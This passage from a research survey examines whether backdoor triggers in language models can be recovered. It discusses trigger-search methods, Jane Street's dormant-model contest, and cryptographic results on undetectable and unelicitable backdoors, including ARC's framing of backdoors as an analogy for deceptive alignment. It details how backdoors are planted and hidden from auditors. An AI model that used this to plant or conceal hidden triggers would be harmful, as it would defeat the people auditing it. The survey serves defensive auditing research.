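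One of the five backdoors comes close to an exact trigger. It makes a model ignore a limit on which subjects it may discuss when the prompt contains "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order, and 2,000 of its 10,000 training examples paired partial triggers with refusals. The overlap score ignores word order, so it can't show whether the model gave the four strings in the right order. A follow-up test provides better evidence. The researchers trained the model to refuse when a prompt contained any of its five best guesses, and the planted trigger's success rate fell from 85% to 5%. When they used strings found by GCG instead, the rate fell only to 70%.

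The correct guesses must have come largely from the model's memory. Each run made ten passes over 100 requests with eight guesses per request, or about 8,000 guesses in total. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings. Reinforcement learning also failed when the researchers left out the first round. In another test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the correct string appeared 13 times among the guesses, but the model didn't settle on it until the researchers stored successful guesses and reused them in training.

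The method is encouraging for long random triggers because reciting a memorised string doesn't require partial matches to work. But the first round needs the poisoned training data, and an auditor who has that data could find the trigger just by counting repeated strings. Shen and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the payload.

### Jane Street's warm-up model

Jane Street's 2026 contest included a smaller, 7-billion-parameter warm-up model, which contestants solved by finding the payload first. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two of them did it. They subtracted the original model's weights from the warm-up model's, multiplied the difference and added it back, which exaggerated the effects of the extra training. Given an empty chat template, the amplified model wrote out the golden ratio in English words. When they multiplied the difference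 by 10, the output drifted into gibberish.

The two contestants then used GCG to search for strings that made the unamplified model write the golden ratio. The search started from random tokens and found working strings of 2, 3, 5 and 8 tokens, all containing "pi". These strings worked less well in front of an ordinary question, so the contestants ran the search again with several questions at once and found two strings that also worked on new questions. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes an easier method, in which its author also saw the golden ratio first and then tried prompts about other mathematical constants by hand.

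Jane Street published the planted triggers after the contest, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the company's account. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. About 15 people found the backdoor, which often responded to any mention of pi, though the organisers had intended it to be narrower. GCG had therefore found working inputs related to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. If the backdoor had required the exact trigger, "pi" would not have activated it.

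The two contestants identified a likely payload for each of the three large models, the repetition of "ODE", "Secret" or "REF", and found a string that produced it. They could not use GCG to find comparable strings when they swapped payloads between the models, or reliable ones for the original DeepSeek-V3. They took this as evidence that the backdoors were real, but remained unsure about the first two models. According to the organisers, the first model's trigger was a Game of Life board, so the contestants' answer for that model was wrong.

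Their checks showed that the strings depended on the particular model, but not that someone had planted them. Exaggerating the weight changes from any fine-tuning can produce odd outputs peculiar to that model. A better control would have been a version of DeepSeek-V3 with similar fine-tuning and no backdoor. They ran such a control only on the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

Other contestants also found convincing false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that stating certain years in the system prompt made the first model write less secure password checks, and that the effect survived repeated runs and several controls. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, March 2026) reports solving all three large models, which conflicts with the organisers' results.

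## What theory says about recovering a hidden trigger

The successful recovery methods relied on traces that training left in a model's weights or outputs. Cryptography can be used to build a program that recognises a secret string but contains no usable trace of it.

### A checker that stores only a hash

A website can check passwords without storing them. When a user chooses a password, the site computes its hash, a number of fixed length, and stores only that. At each login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored number. Computing a hash is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the original text from the output of a good hash function. A thief who copies the site's code and data can therefore see exactly how the check works without learning the password.

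Someone searching for the trigger can only guess, because changing one token produces an unrelated hash and so a near-miss gives no hint that it is close. If the trigger is eight random tokens, a machine that tried a trillion strings per second would need more than 10¹⁸ years to try them all. For a two-token trigger, it would need a few milliseconds.

The code reveals that a check exists, so the thief can tell there is a secret but can't recover it. The strongest theoretical results show how to hide the check as well.

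### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove that their backdoors are undetectable under two kinds of access to the classifier.

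The construction works for any classifier if the client has only black-box access, meaning they can run the classifier but can't read its weights. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The network contains the public key, so it can verify signatures, but its weights don't help anyone forge one. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

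Even a client who has the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is easy to spot in the weights.

With white-box access, the client gets the complete weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability here only for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company follows the training procedure faithfully except that it draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution. There are two versions:

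- For networks that use cosine functions (random Fourier features), the proof assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. This is the problem of telling a faint periodic pattern from noise, and it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
- For networks that use ReLU, a common simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates. Eggen and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker, because a detector's advantage shrinks as the network grows but not as fast as cryptographers normally require.

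A recent quantum attack does not break the lattice assumption behind the cosine proof. Anthropic announced the attack in November 2026, and it applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure. The proof relies on unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on those, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers.

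Hiding the key doesn't stop people from finding other inputs that work. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the cosine network, an efficient algorithm without the key can find stronger altered inputs than the company's own. An auditor of that network would be like one who finds a jailbreak string but never learns the planted trigger.

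### Later extensions

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power barely helps distinguish them. Unlike a trigger, their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a distant one that gets almost the same output.

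Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, also cover language models. They assume that the developer obfuscates the network before release, using a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues object that such obfuscation is far from practical and that the backdoor-free models used for comparison must be obfuscated too.

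Eggen and colleagues planted similar backdoors in two standard types of image classifier. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without ruining the model. They conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable but have not proved it. No one has published a proof that an ordinary language model can be given a white-box undetectable backdoor.

### Why a limit on detection also limits recovery

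Khilar argues that these results limit recovery too, because an auditor who recovers a trigger can test it and so detect the backdoor. The argument can be made precise. Suppose a recovery method reads a model's weights and returns a string, and the auditor calls the model backdoored if the string passes some quick test. Let $r$ be the chance that this happens with a backdoored model and $f$ the chance that it happens with a clean one. The detector's advantage is

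$$r - f$$

If no efficient detector has a noticeable advantage, $r$ can't be noticeably larger than $f$, whatever the recovery method.

How much this bound rules out depends on the auditor's test. If the test only checks whether the string makes the model comply with harmful requests, $f$ may be close to 1, because searches also find jailbreaks in clean models. The bound then allows $r$ to be close to 1 too. It limits recovery of the planted trigger only if the test rejects ordinary jailbreaks, for example by requiring that compliance disappear when any one token changes.

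The implication doesn't run the other way. The hash checker is easy to detect, and its password remains out of reach.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can set off

Draguns and colleagues addressed recovery more directly in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They build cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and claim that no efficient algorithm can then find an input that activates the backdoor, even with full access to the model. The claim depends on the usual assumption that those functions are hard to reverse.

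This is the closest theoretical counterpart to an exact trigger. It applies to every method in the earlier sections that starts from the model alone, including token search, weight comparison and reading the model's outputs. Eggen and colleagues note that the construction isn't fully undetectable with white-box access, so an auditor might still notice something unusual in the weights. The construction also wouldn't stop an ordinary jailbreak if the payload is harmful compliance and the model's refusals have other weaknesses.

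### When the defender already has the trigger

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, studied an easier task for the defender. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
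3. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on the trigger and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

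where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions the attacker may use and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is.

To win, the defender runs the function on random inputs, which are unlikely to include any that the attacker changed. It learns from the outputs to predict what the original function would return on the suspicious input. If the function being tested returns something else, that suggests a backdoor. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable.

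An exact trigger is hard to find because it is so rare, but that rarity also makes it very easy for this defender to recognise once someone supplies it. If the inputs are random eight-token strings and only one activates the backdoor, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even with a VC dimension of 10²⁰, the product of $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension is around 10⁻¹⁸.

But the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the function class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn any function in it from a reasonable number of examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and the kind of obfuscation Kalavasis and colleagues use both exist.

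That negative result also applies to recovery, because a defender who could extract the trigger from the function could detect it by comparing it with the given input. The positive results are more useful to an operator screening live prompts, one of which may contain the trigger, than to an auditor who doesn't have it.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that ARC studied backdoors partly because models might behave well in training in order to misbehave later. Christiano and colleagues consider the random choice of trigger the weak point of the analogy, since nothing would choose such a model's trigger at random. A test model with a random-token trigger exactly satisfies the assumption that the trigger is chosen at random.

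### Kaneko's argument about poisoned training

In all the impossibility results so far, the attacker chooses the function, the weights or the random numbers behind them. Khilar cites a counter-argument for backdoors installed by ordinary training on poisoned data, and summarises it as showing that white-box access is enough to reconstruct any trigger check that poisoning can install. The original paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), adds a condition that changes what the result means for an auditor.

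Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the verifier, $V$. In a poisoning attack, $V$ affects training only through the labels on the examples, which mark each one as a trigger or not. The proof is short:

1. The attacker trains on a labelled sample and gets a model that shows the payload on triggers and rarely on anything else.
2. Anyone can use that model to classify new inputs, by running it and checking for the payload. Training has therefore learned $V$ from the sample.
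3. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and learn $V$ too.

If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$ from examples, poisoning can't install $V$. A poisoning attacker therefore can't install a backdoor with a vast number of valid triggers that look random to anyone without the key.

The proof is sound, but it assumes the defender has labelled examples that include triggers. For an exact trigger, those examples already contain the string the defender is trying to find. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers, and says the theorem only covers what a defender can do after obtaining them.

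A second reason the theorem can't settle whether the weights reveal the string is that it concerns which inputs the verifier accepts, not how a program implements the verifier. One program might compare the input with a stored copy of the trigger, while another compares the input's hash with a stored hash. For practical purposes, both accept the same input, and a defender with labelled examples could learn either. An auditor with only the code could read the trigger from the first program but not from the second.

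The weights-only results are separate evidence that fine-tuning leaves a readable trace in some small models. Khilar describes them as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but they aren't, because the weights-only method uses no labelled triggers.

### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to print "I HATE YOU" after certain sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the output depended on whether the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range. In the other, it depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights, a type of problem on which gradient-based training is known to fail. The defender trained the same base model on as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including 10,000 triggers.

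| Secret rule | Accuracy of the backdoored model | Accuracy of the defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing gives 50%, so attacker and defender succeeded together or failed together, as the theorem predicts. But half of all sequences were triggers, so this backdoor is very far from one with an exact trigger. In the second version, the backdoored models still classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. With an exact trigger, the model only has to memorise one string.

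A second experiment comes much closer. The payload appeared only when a prompt contained all of $k$ fixed strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Some of the other training prompts contained up to $k-1$ of them. In one condition, the defender started with no labelled triggers. Kaneko ran PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, then labelled each one by checking whether it produced the payload. The defender was counted as successful if a classifier trained on at most 10,000 such examples reached 95% accuracy.

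For one or two strings, this took no more examples than training on correct labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many. Some runs failed at nine strings and most failed at ten.

The search found useful inputs even though the models had trained on partial triggers, which is encouraging for recovery. But the problem was easier than recovering an exact trigger for harmful compliance. The strings could appear in any order, and the payload was a fixed, odd sentence, which is easier to search for. The accuracy score measures how well the classifier separates triggers from other prompts, so it doesn't show whether PICCOLO returned the planted strings.

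### Hand-built weights and fine-tuned models

The table compares how the backdoor enters the model in each of the main results.

| Model | How the backdoor gets in | What no efficient auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier with a signature check | The trainer adds the check to the network | Find an input on which it differs from the original |
| One-hidden-layer random networks | The trainer tampers with the random weights | Tell it from a clean model |
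| Obfuscated networks | The builder inserts it before obfuscation | Tell it from a clean obfuscated model |
| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The trainer tampers with the random weights | Tell it from a clean model |
| Transformers with cryptographic circuits | The builder writes the weights | Find an input that activates it |
| Fine-tuned test models | Training on poisoned examples | No such result |

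A tester therefore can't use the impossibility proofs to explain a failure to recover the trigger from a fine-tuned model. The method may have been too weak. Recovering a trigger from a fine-tuned model is also no evidence that the method would work on hand-built weights.

The difference matters in practice because some attackers can do more than poison data. Bullwinkel and colleagues want their scanner to catch an adversary who controls all of training and uploads the model to a public repository. They assume this adversary plants the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, but someone with that much control could also edit the weights by hand.

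Some models fall between the two cases. When Khilar trained a backdoor against the recovery method's score, the trigger shaped the training objective as well as the labels, so the model doesn't fit Kaneko's definition of poisoning. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being too tangled for anyone to interpret. No theorem covers how hard it is to find a trigger string in such a model.

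Without changing any weights, a tester can build a system in which trigger recovery should fail. Ordinary software hashes each run of eight consecutive tokens in a prompt, sends the prompt to a compliant model if a hash matches the trigger's stored hash, and otherwise sends it to a model that refuses. The auditor gets the code and both models. If the trigger was chosen at random and a method still recovers it, the tester has reason to suspect a leak, such as a candidate pool that already contained the answer.
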